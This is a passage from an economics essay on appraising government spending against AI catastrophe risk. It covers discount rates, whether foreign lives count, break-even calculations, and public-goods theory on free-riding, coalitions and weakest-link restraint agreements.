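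Moving from the highest discount rate to the lowest makes a benefit ten years away worth 1.7 times as much. The two American calculations differ far more, by a factor of at least 20, on what the spending achieves. A ministry that expects the danger within a decade can therefore use its standard rate and concentrate on the evidence that the programme works.

The discount rate can decide whether spending against later dangers passes a cost-benefit test. A benefit 30 years away is worth almost five times as much at 1.5% as at 7%. If the $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley propose prevented the same number of American deaths 30 years from now instead of ten, its benefit on their cautious assumptions would be about $170 billion at 7% and over $800 billion at 1.5%, so it would fail under one government's rate and pass easily under another's.

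### The catastrophe already inside the rate

The British allowance for catastrophe, L, causes a particular difficulty for AI. HM Treasury says it covers unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as a natural disaster unrelated to the project. It also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to be largest when people are already doing well.

This makes sense for a road. A disaster might destroy the road or its users before year 30, so the benefits expected in that year deserve less than full weight. Taken literally, 1% a year means a 74% chance that the benefits of year 30 arrive, and a 37% chance for those of year 100. Few people think the risk to civilisation is that high. Toby Ord's estimates put existential risk at 17% for the century, or about 0.19% a year. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, their independent review for the Treasury,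 Freeman and Groom (2026) explain that L mixes existential risk with individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities", so it isn't meant as a forecast of catastrophe.

Whatever mix of risks L represents, safety spending is meant to reduce some of them, but the discount rate treats them all as fixed. If L rises with the danger, an appraisal gives a programme less credit for each future death it prevents. For example, if AI raised the yearly danger to 5% and HM Treasury updated L to match, the discount rate for lives would rise from 1.5% to 5.5%, and the present value of 100 lives saved ten years from now would fall from 86 to 59.

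An official can avoid this problem by forecasting the chance of an AI catastrophe in each year, with and without the programme, and taking that risk out of the discount rate. Part of L should stay, because a nuclear war in year five would erase the benefit of preventing an AI disaster in year ten. The correction is modest. Even removing all of L would lower the rate for lives to 0.5%, which would raise the value of a benefit ten years away by 10% and one 30 years away by 35%.

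### The 2026 review

Freeman and Groom would keep L at 1% for ordinary projects but redefine it to measure only how closely a project's benefits follow the whole economy. A railway, for example, is busiest when people are prosperous and an extra pound matters least to them, so its benefits should be discounted at a somewhat higher rate. Freeman and Groom add this 1% to a risk-free rate of 2%, for a total discount rate of 3%.

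The 2% also includes an adjustment for disasters. They lower expected growth to 1.5% and raise μ to 1.25, then subtract half a percentage point because the possibility of a severe slump gives society a reason to save:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They round this up to 2% after comparing it with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey and foreign guidance.

Of Freeman and Groom's proposals, the important one for AI concerns what they call social insurance, public programmes that protect society against severe shocks. A household accepts a poor average return on fire insurance because the policy pays out when the house has burned down and money is scarce. By the same reasoning, Freeman and Groom propose a risk premium of −0.5% for pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, which gives a total discount rate of 1.5%. Departments would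 need the Treasury's consent to use this rate.

AI safety seems to belong in this group, since it protects the whole of society against a severe shock. But the low rate assumes that the benefit comes when people are poor, and an AI catastrophe might come after AI had made them much richer. In that case the usual argument favours a higher rate, though richer people also pay more for safety, which pushes the other way. Two approaches that Freeman and Groom favour suit AI better than arguing over half a percentage point in the rate. For projects that could change economic growth itself, they recommend a full welfare analysis instead of a standard rate. For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, they prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open.

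They would also abolish the separate rate for health. Officials would convert health benefits into money in the year they arrive, using a value per unit of health that rises with incomes by about 2% a year, and then discount them at the same rate as everything else. At the standard 3%, health benefits would in effect be discounted by about 1% a year. A life-saving programme that also qualified as social insurance would be discounted at only 1.5%, less than the 2% growth in value, so a life saved ten years from now would count for about 5% more than one saved today.

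The government has adopted part of this. WDEZ reported in September 2026 that the Treasury would cut the standard rate to 3%, and EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) dates the Treasury's formal response to 28 October, the day of the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *UK Budget 2026* (2026), expects the lower rate to help long-lived infrastructure. The lower rate does little for programmes that address dangers in the next ten years, since it raises the present value of a £100 benefit in year ten only from £71 to £74. How the Treasury treats life-saving programmes and social insurance matters more for AI, and the rate cut does not settle that.

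### Whose lives count: the dispute over carbon

For AI, the rule on whose lives count affects an appraisal far more than the discount rate does. An appraisal that counts only Americans leaves out about 96% of the lives a programme might save. Under the 2003 text of Circular A-4, agencies focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 text was more flexible and explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. In Britain, HM Treasury handles foreign aid separately and warns that its standard discount rate may not suit projects that benefit people in other countries, where growth and the risk of catastrophe can be very different.

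American administrations have already disagreed over this rule in climate policy. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas spreads around the world, so most of the harm from a tonne emitted in America falls on foreigners, just as most of the benefit of American AI safety spending would go to them. In 2010 an Obama administration working group chose a central value of $21 a tonne, counting harm everywhere. It put the American share at between 7% and 23%, or roughly $1.50 to $5. The 23% figure was the American share of world GDP.

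The first Trump administration switched to counting only domestic harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the old and new estimates in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). The value for emissions in 2020 fell from about $50 to about $7 at a 3% discount rate, and to about $1 at 7%. The Biden administration returned to global harm in 2021 with an interim value of $51. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised the figure to $190, using newer estimates of damage and a 2% rate. President Trump disbanded the working group in January 2025, and his administration has since told agencies to avoid putting a money value on these emissions unless the law requires it.

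Shulman and Thornley cite the global carbon value as a precedent for counting foreign lives in catastrophe policy, and note that using it can change whether rules for power plants and vehicles are judged worthwhile. The precedent is weak because governments have often reversed it.

Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi argue for the domestic figure in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits in U.S. Regulatory Analyses* (2016). They argue that Americans pay for American regulations, and that the orders governing regulatory analysis refer to benefits to the American public. They also object to counting foreigners in only one field. If every agency gave foreigners equal standing, the government would have to rethink its defence spending and immigration policy and move a great deal of money to poor countries, which supporters of the global figure rarely propose.

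One reply is that harm abroad also hurts Americans. Droughts and wars in other countries affect American trade, investments and military commitments, and a model that counts only damage inside US borders misses these effects. Under this argument, only harm to Americans counts, but that includes harm that reaches them from abroad. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a disaster that killed mostly foreigners would still ruin the economies that Americans trade with.

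A more ambitious reply, made by Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz in *Think Global* (2017), is that the United States should use the global value because it wants other countries to do the same. Suppose each tonne of emissions causes $100 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers 15% of that damage and produces 15% of the world's emissions. If it cuts a tonne and no other country responds, it avoids $15 of damage to itself, which is the correct value for a selfish government to use. If every other country cuts its emissions in the same proportion, each tonne cut at home brings another 5.7 tonnes of cuts abroad. The country then gains $15 × 6.7, or about $100, so the global value is correct even for a selfish government.

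In *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2018), Matthew Kotchen develops a theory in which a government that cares only about its own citizens would generally want all countries, itself included, to use a social cost of carbon above its domestic one, because it gains from other countries' emissions cuts. But other countries may not adopt the value it prefers. Canada based its carbon values on the American ones, which shows that governments can copy each other's methods but is weaker evidence that American emissions cuts cause Canadian ones.

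American courts have tended to accept the global figure but have not required it. In 2016 a federal appeals court let the Department of Energy count global benefits in its standards for commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected the domestic-only figure that the first Trump administration had used to justify repealing limits on methane leaks. Britain avoids the question by basing its carbon price on the cost of meeting its own emissions targets.

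The reciprocity argument is harder to make for AI research than for carbon cuts. A government can respond to a neighbour's emissions cut by making its own, and both cuts help. When a neighbour publishes a working safety method, the cheapest response is to use it and spend less on research. The argument is stronger for rules on testing and limits on dangerous development, which protect everyone better when more countries adopt them. In either case, an official who counts benefits abroad on grounds of reciprocity should have some evidence that foreign governments will respond in kind.

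### When citizens care about foreigners and descendants

Foreign and future lives can also enter a national appraisal through citizens' preferences. Cost-benefit analysis measures what a country's own people would pay for something, whatever their reasons. If they would pay to protect strangers abroad or people born in 200 years, an official can count that amount as a benefit to citizens without giving the people protected any standing.

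There are precedents in environmental policy. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, economists working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. Most of those households would never visit that coast. The median answer was about $31, or about $2.8 billion for the whole country.

Shulman and Thornley want to extend this to what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge that would help survivors rebuild civilisation. Advocates can try to persuade the public that these goods matter, and governments should then fund as much as people are willing to pay for. If 330 million Americans would each pay $5, the figure in their example, the government could spend $1.65 billion, which is enough for a serious project.

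Sums of this size are too small to replace the national-interest case. In the earlier example of a country of 50 million, adding $5 per citizen for the 82,500 foreigners saved raises the benefit of the $1 billion programme from $5 billion to $5.25 billion. This values each foreign life at about $3,000. For the country of 5 million, the same $5 raises the benefit from $500 million to $525 million, still little more than half the cost. Its citizens would have to be willing to pay $100 each for the lives of foreigners for the benefit to match the programme's cost.

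The measurements are also unreliable. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues found that people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents seem to express general support for a cause with little regard for how much their money would achieve. A survey about cutting a tiny probability of extinction would probably have the same defect, so its answers might justify some spending but could hardly show that one programme is worth ten times as much as another.

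Adding what citizens would pay to protect one another can count the same benefit twice, because the calculation already includes what each would pay for their own safety. Under national standing, counting what citizens would pay to protect foreigners does not raise this problem, because the calculation excludes what foreigners would pay for their own safety.

### Appraising AI catastrophe under these rules

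It is unclear whether any government has published a cost-benefit appraisal of AI catastrophe risk, though some official work comes close. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security as a 2022 law required, covers AI alongside threats such as nuclear war and asteroids. It assesses the dangers but does not compare the monetary value of particular measures with their cost. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its AI Act estimates what companies would pay to comply, but it focuses mainly on unsafe products and violations of fundamental rights.

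Agencies can evaluate a measure even when the probability of the harm it addresses is uncertain. The 2003 text of Circular A-4 recommends a break-even calculation when analysts cannot quantify an important benefit. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for security rules, calculating how many terrorist attacks a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost.

A British official could do the same for AI. The country has about 69 million people, and its transport ministry values preventing one death at roughly £2 million. Suppose a £1 billion programme, paid for now, reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill the whole population ten years from now. At the 1.5% discount rate for lives, the programme breaks even if it lowers that risk by 1 in 119,000. At 3.5%, it must lower the risk by 1 in 98,000. The low British value per life affects the result much more than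 the choice between those rates. With a value of £8 million, closer to American practice, the programme would break even at 1.5% if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 476,000.

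## Economic theory: what a country should pay when it acts alone

A break-even calculation like the British one tests whether a single programme is worth its cost, but a government must also decide how much to spend in total. If it considers only its own people, it should keep spending until the last dollar brings them just one dollar of benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that safety programmes cost $1 billion each and become less useful as the easy work runs out. The first lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and each later one achieves half as much as the one before. With a life valued at $10 million and no discounting, three countries would gain these amounts:

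| Programme | Fall in risk | Gain to 5 million people | Gain to 50 million | Gain to 340 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $34 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 200,000 | $0.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $17 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 400,000 | $0.13 billion | $1.25 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 4 | 1 in 800,000 | $0.06 billion | $0.63 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 1.6 million | $0.03 billion | $0.31 billion | $2.1 billion |
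| 6 | 1 in 3.2 million | $0.02 billion | $0.16 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 7 | 1 in 6.4 million | $0.01 billion | $0.08 billion | $0.5 billion |

Acting alone, the largest country funds six programmes, the middle one funds three and the smallest funds none. In symbols, a country that spends anything should stop where

−δ′(G) × n × v = 1.

G is what the whole world spends, −δ′(G) is the fall in risk from one more dollar, n is the country's population, and v is its value of a statistical life. If the left side is below one before the country has spent anything, it should spend nothing.

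Because G includes everyone's spending, each government has to take what other countries spend as given. If a neighbour has already paid for the first two programmes, the country of 50 million funds only the third. Economists call the outcome a Nash equilibrium when every country does the best it can for itself given what the others spend.

The rule applies to the last dollar, so an official who tests a whole package can approve too much spending. For the country of 50 million, the first four programmes together cost $4 billion and bring $9.4 billion in benefits, so they would pass as a package even though the fourth costs more than it is worth.

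### Two ways to measure a country's share

The same test can start from a global calculation. A project passes nationally when

country's share of the benefit × global benefit-cost ratio ≥ 1.

A country that receives 5% of a project's global benefit should pay for the project alone only if that benefit is at least 20 times the cost.

A country's share of the benefit depends on how the global calculation values lives. If every life has the same value, a country's share is its share of world population, about 4% for the United States. If each life is valued by what that person would pay for their own safety, the American share is larger because richer people can afford to pay more. If that amount is proportional to income, a country's share equals its share of world income, about 26% for the United States. The table uses rounded figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

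| Country | Population | GDP | Share of world population | Share of world income | Global ratio needed, equal lives | Global ratio needed, willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $31 trillion | 4.1% | 26% | 24 | 4 |
| China | 1.41 billion | $19 trillion | 17% | 17% | 6 | 6 |
| India | 1.46 billion | $4.1 trillion | 18% | 3.5% | 6 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | $4.0 trillion | 0.8% | 3.4% | 120 | 29 |
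| Singapore | 6.1 million | $0.57 trillion | 0.07% | 0.5% | 1,400 | 200 |

China's share is almost the same on both measures because its income per head is close to the world average. India's share of world population is more than 20 times Britain's, but their shares of world income are about equal.

Officials can convert a global benefit-cost ratio into an American one using the US share of either world population (4.1%) or world income (26%), but the right share depends on how the global ratio was calculated. If every life is valued at $10 million, a $1 billion programme that lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 has a global ratio of 830. Multiplying by the population share gives an American ratio of 34. If foreign lives are instead valued in proportion to income, the global ratio is about 130, and multiplying by the income share also gives 34. Multiplying 830 by the income share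 mixes the two methods and gives more than 200, which overstates the American benefit sixfold.

### Break-even budgets in three countries

Official values of a life do not follow income closely. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million, more than four times the British transport ministry's £2 million (about $2.7 million), although American income per head is only about one and a half times as high. Different methods may explain part of the gap. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death.

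Singapore has no comparably well-known official figure, so the table uses both the British and American values. The American value may fit better, since average incomes in Singapore and the United States are close. Each row shows how much $1 billion of spending must lower each person's risk of death to pay for itself, again without discounting.

| Country and value per life | Value of all its lives | Break-even risk reduction | As a part of a 1% risk |
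|---|---|---|---|
| United States, $11.8 million | $4,000 trillion | 1 in 4 million | one part in 40,000 |
| United Kingdom, $2.7 million | $186 trillion | 1 in 186,000 | one part in 1,900 |
| Singapore, $11.8 million | $72 trillion | 1 in 72,000 | one part in 720 |
| Singapore, $2.7 million | $16 trillion | 1 in 16,000 | one part in 160 |

Nearly a third of the people living in Singapore are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Leaving them out of the population raises the requirement from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

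A small country would rarely consider spending $1 billion, which is almost 0.2% of Singapore's GDP. If each government instead spends 0.01% of GDP, the United States spends $3.1 billion and Singapore spends $57 million. With the American value per life applied to both, each country breaks even if its spending lowers the risk by about 1 in 1.3 million. The burden on each taxpayer is similar, but Singapore has to achieve the same reduction with far less money. That is possible if a few cheap projects are unusually effective and nobody else has funded them.

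### Jones's model for smaller countries

Jones's baseline answer, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, does not account for a country's size. The derivation below extends his model, and its results are not his.

His test of whether a country should spend anything multiplies the effectiveness of the first dollars by people's willingness to pay. If the product exceeds one, the country should spend something. The baseline product is 3 with his approximation for effectiveness, ξ × T, and about 4.2 with the exact expression, −T × ln(1 − ξ). Both are well above one, so by this test the United States should spend something.

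Now take a country with American incomes and k times the American population. If it gives up 1% of its income, it raises only k times as much money and lowers the risk by only k times as much. Each citizen's sacrifice is the same, and so is the value of a given fall in risk to each citizen. The product therefore becomes 4.2 × k, and the country should spend something only if

k > 1 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 0.24.

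A country with American incomes and fewer than about 80 million people should therefore spend nothing, even if no other country is spending. Jones's approximation puts the threshold at one-third of the US population, or about 113 million people.

Suppose next that the United States has already spent its own best amount. In the baseline this removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and because of the shape of Jones's risk formula, each further dollar then achieves only a third as much as the first. The product falls from 4.2 × k to about 1.4 × k, so

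k > 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.7.

The threshold is now about 240 million people. No country other than the United States has both American-level incomes and enough people to pass either version of the test.

Poorer countries can be included by assuming that the value of a life is proportional to income. Total GDP is then the relevant measure of a country's size. Britain and India each have about 13% of American GDP and Singapore has about 2%, so all three should spend nothing whatever the United States does. China's GDP is a little over 60% of America's. If China acted alone, it should spend about 15% of its GDP a year, but if the United States had already spent its optimal amount, China should spend nothing. China would then be free-riding, while Britain, India and Singapore would not, because they would have spent nothing anyway.

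### How far the thresholds can be trusted

These thresholds have the same units problem as Jones's baseline, where ten years of payments seem to count as one. Counting all ten years divides the product by ten, to 0.42, so at a 1% risk only a country with at least 2.4 times American GDP should start.

The next table gives the smallest GDP, relative to US GDP, at which a country should start spending if no other country does. This threshold falls in proportion as the risk rises.

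| Risk over ten years without spending | Jones's accounting | Payments counted in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Britain and India barely pass the test under Jones's accounting if the risk is 2%. When payments are counted in full, they pass only if the risk is at least about 18%. China passes at a risk of 5% under either accounting.

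The result depends even more on how much the first dollars lower the risk. Under Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of spending against three threats. On average, each billion dollars of it lowers a person's risk of death by 1 in 720,000 on their cautious assumption and 1 in 144,000 on the one they find more realistic. The last row below is a hypothetical case in which the first billion pays for a few neglected but very effective projects. The ratios use the values per life from the previous section, with the American value for Singapore.

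| Effect of the first $1 billion | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, 1 in 9 million | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious, 1 in 720,000 | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| Shulman and Thornley, realistic, 1 in 144,000 | 28 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Cheap early gains, 1 in 50,000 | 80 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The United States passes on every row except the first. Britain's result differs between the assumption that the same two people regard as cautious and the one they regard as realistic. Singapore passes only if early reductions in risk are cheap. Low current spending suggests that some cheap projects remain, but it does little to show that they would reduce a 1% risk by one part in 500, as the last row requires.

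Cheap early gains are also available only once, so if a large country has already funded the best projects, a small country gets lower returns from what is left. A higher risk has a similar effect because it gives the United States reason to spend more. At a 10% risk on Jones's accounting, the United States would spend nearly 40% of its GDP, and another country would have reason to add to that only if its own GDP were more than a third of America's. High risk or cheap gains can therefore justify spending by a small state acting alone, but mainly while large states spend less than their own interest requires.

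### Privileged groups

The three countries in the illustration are a privileged group in Mancur Olson's sense, because the country of 340 million will fund six programmes whether or not the others help.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains how members of an alliance respond to each other's spending. It covers military alliances such as NATO, but the logic applies to any good that several countries share. In its example, two countries face the same costs, but Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does. Each would buy some defence alone. When they form an alliance, each benefits from what the other buys and begins to cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total has fallen to the amount it would have bought alone. That is more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys nothing and Big Atlantis buys all the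 defence.

This extreme result assumes that paying for defence does not make a country noticeably poorer. Olson and Zeckhauser relax this assumption in an example where Big Atlantis is twice the size of Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and incomes per head. If the two contributed in proportion to their size, one more unit of defence would still be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, at the same cost to either country. Big Atlantis would want more defence or Little Atlantis would want less, so the larger country would again pay more than its proportional share, though not necessarily the full cost.

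Jones's model includes this effect, which is why the threshold is 0.7 rather than one. Americans who have given up 15.8% of their income feel the loss of another dollar about 1.4 times as much as before. A country with 70% of US GDP that has given up nothing is therefore equally willing to pay for the next dollar of safety. At realistic budgets of a few billion dollars, the sacrifice is far too small to have this effect, so if countries agree about the risk and the value of a life, the threshold rises almost to one and only the largest economy should pay.

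Olson and Zeckhauser describe an exception in which burdens do not fall disproportionately on the largest member. In an all-out war, a country may want so much more defence that it does not shift any of its own spending to other things when an ally helps. Britain maintained or perhaps increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944, while American mobilisation added more and more to Allied strength. A government that saw AI as an emergency of that kind might behave similarly, but a ministry comparing AI safety with roads and hospitals would probably respond to an ally's spending by moving some of its own money elsewhere.

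In this theory, the larger country is the one for which safety is worth more in money, which depends on beliefs as well as GDP. If the British government thought safety spending could remove eight times as much risk as the US government thought it could, the next dollar of safety would be worth about the same to both. *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, which applies Olson's ideas to climate change, lists other differences between nations, including vulnerability, past emissions and level of development. Any of these can make a country's stake larger or smaller than its size suggests.

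Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers may act as a privileged group in AI safety, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They also warn that great powers that decide separately may race one another, which could cancel some of the protection their spending provides. The Big Atlantis illustration leaves out this possibility, so six programmes funded by one country always lower the risk. If the same country also sped up AI development to stay ahead of a rival, the world might be no safer.

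### When one country's spending replaces another's

Governments sometimes hope to raise total spending on safety by transferring money to the countries most willing to spend it that way. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved that under certain conditions such a transfer does not change the total. If every party to the transfer already contributes to the public good and continues to do so, the recipient raises its contribution by exactly the amount it receives, and the payer cuts its own by the same amount.

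Suppose two countries have incomes of $83 billion and $81 billion, and each wants to spend $20 on itself for every $1 spent on safety worldwide, whoever pays for it. In equilibrium, each country spends $80 billion on itself, so they contribute $3 billion and $1 billion to safety, for a total of $4 billion. If the richer country gives the poorer one $1 billion, each has an income of $82 billion and contributes $2 billion. Total safety spending is still $4 billion, and each country still spends $80 billion on itself.

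Warr's proof does not need the two countries to have the same tastes. A contributor adjusts its budget until it is indifferent between spending another dollar on itself and spending it on safety. For given prices, what it spends on itself then depends only on the total amount of safety, which can be written hᵢ(G) for country i. Adding up all the contributors' budgets gives

total income − G = h₁(G) + h₂(G) + …

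The equation contains the contributors' total income but not how that income is divided, so a transfer between them leaves G unchanged.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised the result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), showing that a small transfer among contributors has no effect, while a larger one can change who contributes and therefore how much everyone provides. In the example, both countries contribute only because their incomes are nearly equal. With incomes of $90 billion and $74 billion, the richer one would provide about $4.3 billion and the poorer one nothing. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) assume that all parties have the same tastes and derive the minimum income at which one begins to contribute. They also cite earlier work showing that in a large group only the richest member contributes.

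When a government raises its safety spending, other contributors cut theirs for a related reason. As Olson and Zeckhauser point out, a dollar of safety from abroad is like a dollar of extra income to a country that already contributes. The country will use a little of it for more safety and the rest for other things. In the two-country example, it wants total safety spending to rise by only 1/21 of a dollar, so it cuts its own contribution by about 95 cents. In Jones's baseline, extended as above, the United States would cut its spending by about 75 cents for each dollar that foreigners added.

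This makes a small state's contribution look almost pointless. If Britain spent $100 million on safety while the United States was already spending its own optimal amount in Jones's baseline, the United States would cut its spending by about $75 million. World spending would rise by only about $25 million, and most of Britain's money would in effect go to American taxpayers.

The theorem has strict conditions, however. Warr's version covers one public good, and the proof does not extend directly to several. The theorem also assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of safety whoever spends it. If British researchers have skills or access that American ones lack, American cuts would not fully undo their work. The economist Andreoni reports that other theorists object more broadly that the theory predicts "much more neutrality than is credible". He adds that the model predicts almost no one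 will contribute in a large economy, which does not fit organisations such as the American Red Cross.

Experimental evidence supports the theorem's prediction about total contributions better than its prediction about individual ones. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which an unexpected redistribution of income among group members did not change the group's total contribution. Individual members, however, tended to adjust their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

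For AI, the most important limit on crowding out is that it can remove only money that others would otherwise have spent. If the United States adds $1 billion a year, foreign governments cannot cut $950 million in response, because their budgets total far less than that. They may still cancel planned increases, and AI companies may cut their own safety work. Most of what a small country spends is also likely to add to the world total, as long as large countries are not following the unilateral rule. A large country reduces its contribution in response to foreign spending only if it was already following that rule, and worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk has been so low that no large country seems to have been close to doing so.

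## Economic theory: what countries gain by paying together

A country that decides alone stops spending when the last dollar brings its own people only a dollar of benefit. Countries that decide together should continue until the last dollar brings a dollar of benefit to all of them combined. With n for a country's population and v for its value of a statistical life, as before, the rule for coordinated spending is

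−δ′(G) × (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …) = 1.

Economists call this Samuelson's condition. Paul Samuelson set out the mathematics in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), crediting the underlying theory to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) points out that the simple rule assumes taxes do not distort the economy. If a tax also discourages work or investment, the benefits may have to exceed a dollar, though economists disagree about the size and even the direction of the correction.

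The condition does not always call for much more spending. In the earlier series of $1 billion programmes, where each achieves half as much as the one before, the country of 340 million funds six alone. The world should fund eight if the value of a life is proportional to income, or ten if every life is worth $10 million. But the first six deliver 98% of the risk reduction that the whole series could produce. Cooperation matters more when returns fall slowly, or when a useful project is too large for any one country.

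### A measure too expensive for one country

The $1 trillion measure that Shulman and Thornley describe would lower the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Americans would gain $646 billion on the cautious assumptions, so the United States needs partners, but Shulman and Thornley do not work out which ones. If the value of a life is proportional to income, each country's benefit is proportional to its GDP:

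| Who pays | Combined GDP | Combined benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31 trillion | $0.65 trillion | 0.65 |
| United States and China | $50 trillion | $1.04 trillion | 1.04 |
| The G7 countries | about $52 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.08 |
| Every country | about $119 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 2.5 |

How the members split the bill matters as much as who they are. If the United States and China share it in proportion to GDP, the United States pays $620 billion for a benefit of $646 billion, and China pays $380 billion for $396 billion. If they pay half each, China loses about $100 billion and has no reason to sign.

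The two-country coalition has one advantage over the worldwide one. The project collapses if either partner withdraws, so neither can benefit without paying. In a worldwide coalition, Britain's share would be about $34 billion. If Britain left, the others would still gain more than twice what they paid and would probably go ahead, so Britain would keep its money and still be protected.

### Four countries in Jones's model

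The next example applies Jones's baseline to four identical countries, each the size of the United States. Jones did not calculate these results himself. If the four decide separately, each spends 4.8% of GDP a year for ten years, and together they lower the risk from 1% to 0.63%. If they choose the amount that is best for all four, each spends 9.5% and the risk falls to 0.54%. After subtracting the extra cost, each country gains the equivalent of about 6% of its income.

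The agreement is hard to keep, however. Suppose that only some of the four join, that the members choose what is best for their group, and that the others then do what is best for themselves:

| Countries in the agreement | Each member spends, % of GDP | Each outsider spends, % of GDP | Risk that remains | Gain to a member, % of income | Gain to an outsider, % of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
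| None | – | 4.8 | 0.63% | – | 0 |
| Two | 13.3 | 0 | 0.58% | −4 | 11 |
| Three | 11.1 | 0 | 0.55% | 2.5 | 15 |
| Four | 9.5 | – | 0.54% | 6 | – |

No group of any size holds together by itself. When two of the four countries cooperate, the other two stop spending altogether, and the pair end up worse off than if they had never agreed. A member of the full group gains 6%, but would gain 15% by leaving while the other three carried on.

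The four countries could write a clause that cancels the agreement unless everyone joins. A country that left would then gain nothing. But the remaining three would still gain 2.5% by continuing, so a government thinking of leaving may doubt that they would cancel.

These figures have the same units problem as Jones's baseline. When all ten years of payments count in full, the four countries spend nothing if they decide separately, and the risk stays at 1%. If they decide together, they should each spend 1.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk to 0.81%. The potential gain is much smaller, about 0.6% of income, but three of the countries can now sustain an agreement. Each spends about 1% of GDP, and none wants to leave because the other two would then spend nothing. The fourth country still does better outside the agreement.

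The two versions show that an agreement is more likely to last when the other members would stop spending if one left, though neither version describes likely budgets.

### How contributions combine

In Jones's formula a dollar does the same good whoever spends it, but for many public goods it matters who spends it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall on his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch adds no protection. He called this a weakest-link good and contrasted it with defence against a missile, where only the best shot counts.

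Todd Sandler, who studies international public goods, added intermediate cases, in which the lowest or highest contribution matters most but the others also count. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the same ideas to global threats. One country can deflect an asteroid for everyone, but the world eradicates a disease only when the last country with an outbreak stops it.

A published method for making AI systems do what people intend is close to a best-effort good. Once one laboratory has found it, a second laboratory that finds it adds little. Suppose such a method costs $20 billion to develop and lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, Americans gain $34 billion, so the United States should pay even if nobody else does, and the world is no worse off for the others' not contributing. If the method costs $40 billion, no country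 of that size or smaller will develop it alone, although the worldwide benefit is many times the cost. A joint project would then get it developed.

In real research, nobody knows which approach will succeed, so separate national programmes can be worth having if they try different things. For example, if two independent projects each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%.

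Restraint in developing dangerous AI is a weakest-link good. If ten states can build a system that might escape human control and nine hold back, the tenth can still cause a catastrophe. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that an agreement must control every place with enough capacity to violate it. They warn that this becomes harder if dangerous abilities require less computing power over time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite research suggesting that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, which many more governments and companies could afford.

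When several companies hold equally capable dangerous models, protection against theft depends on the company with the weakest security, because a thief needs only one model. In cases like this, a rich country may get more protection from paying for security or inspections abroad than from tightening its own controls further.

| Kind of work | How contributions combine | Likely result without an agreement | What an agreement can add |
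|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | Mostly best effort | The country with most to gain pays, or nobody does | A joint project that no member would fund alone |
| Testing many models, finding flaws, small research grants | Mostly addition | Large countries pay and others cut back | Agreed shares or matching |
| Restraint, protection of models from theft | Mostly weakest link | The least careful country sets the level | Inspection, aid and penalties |

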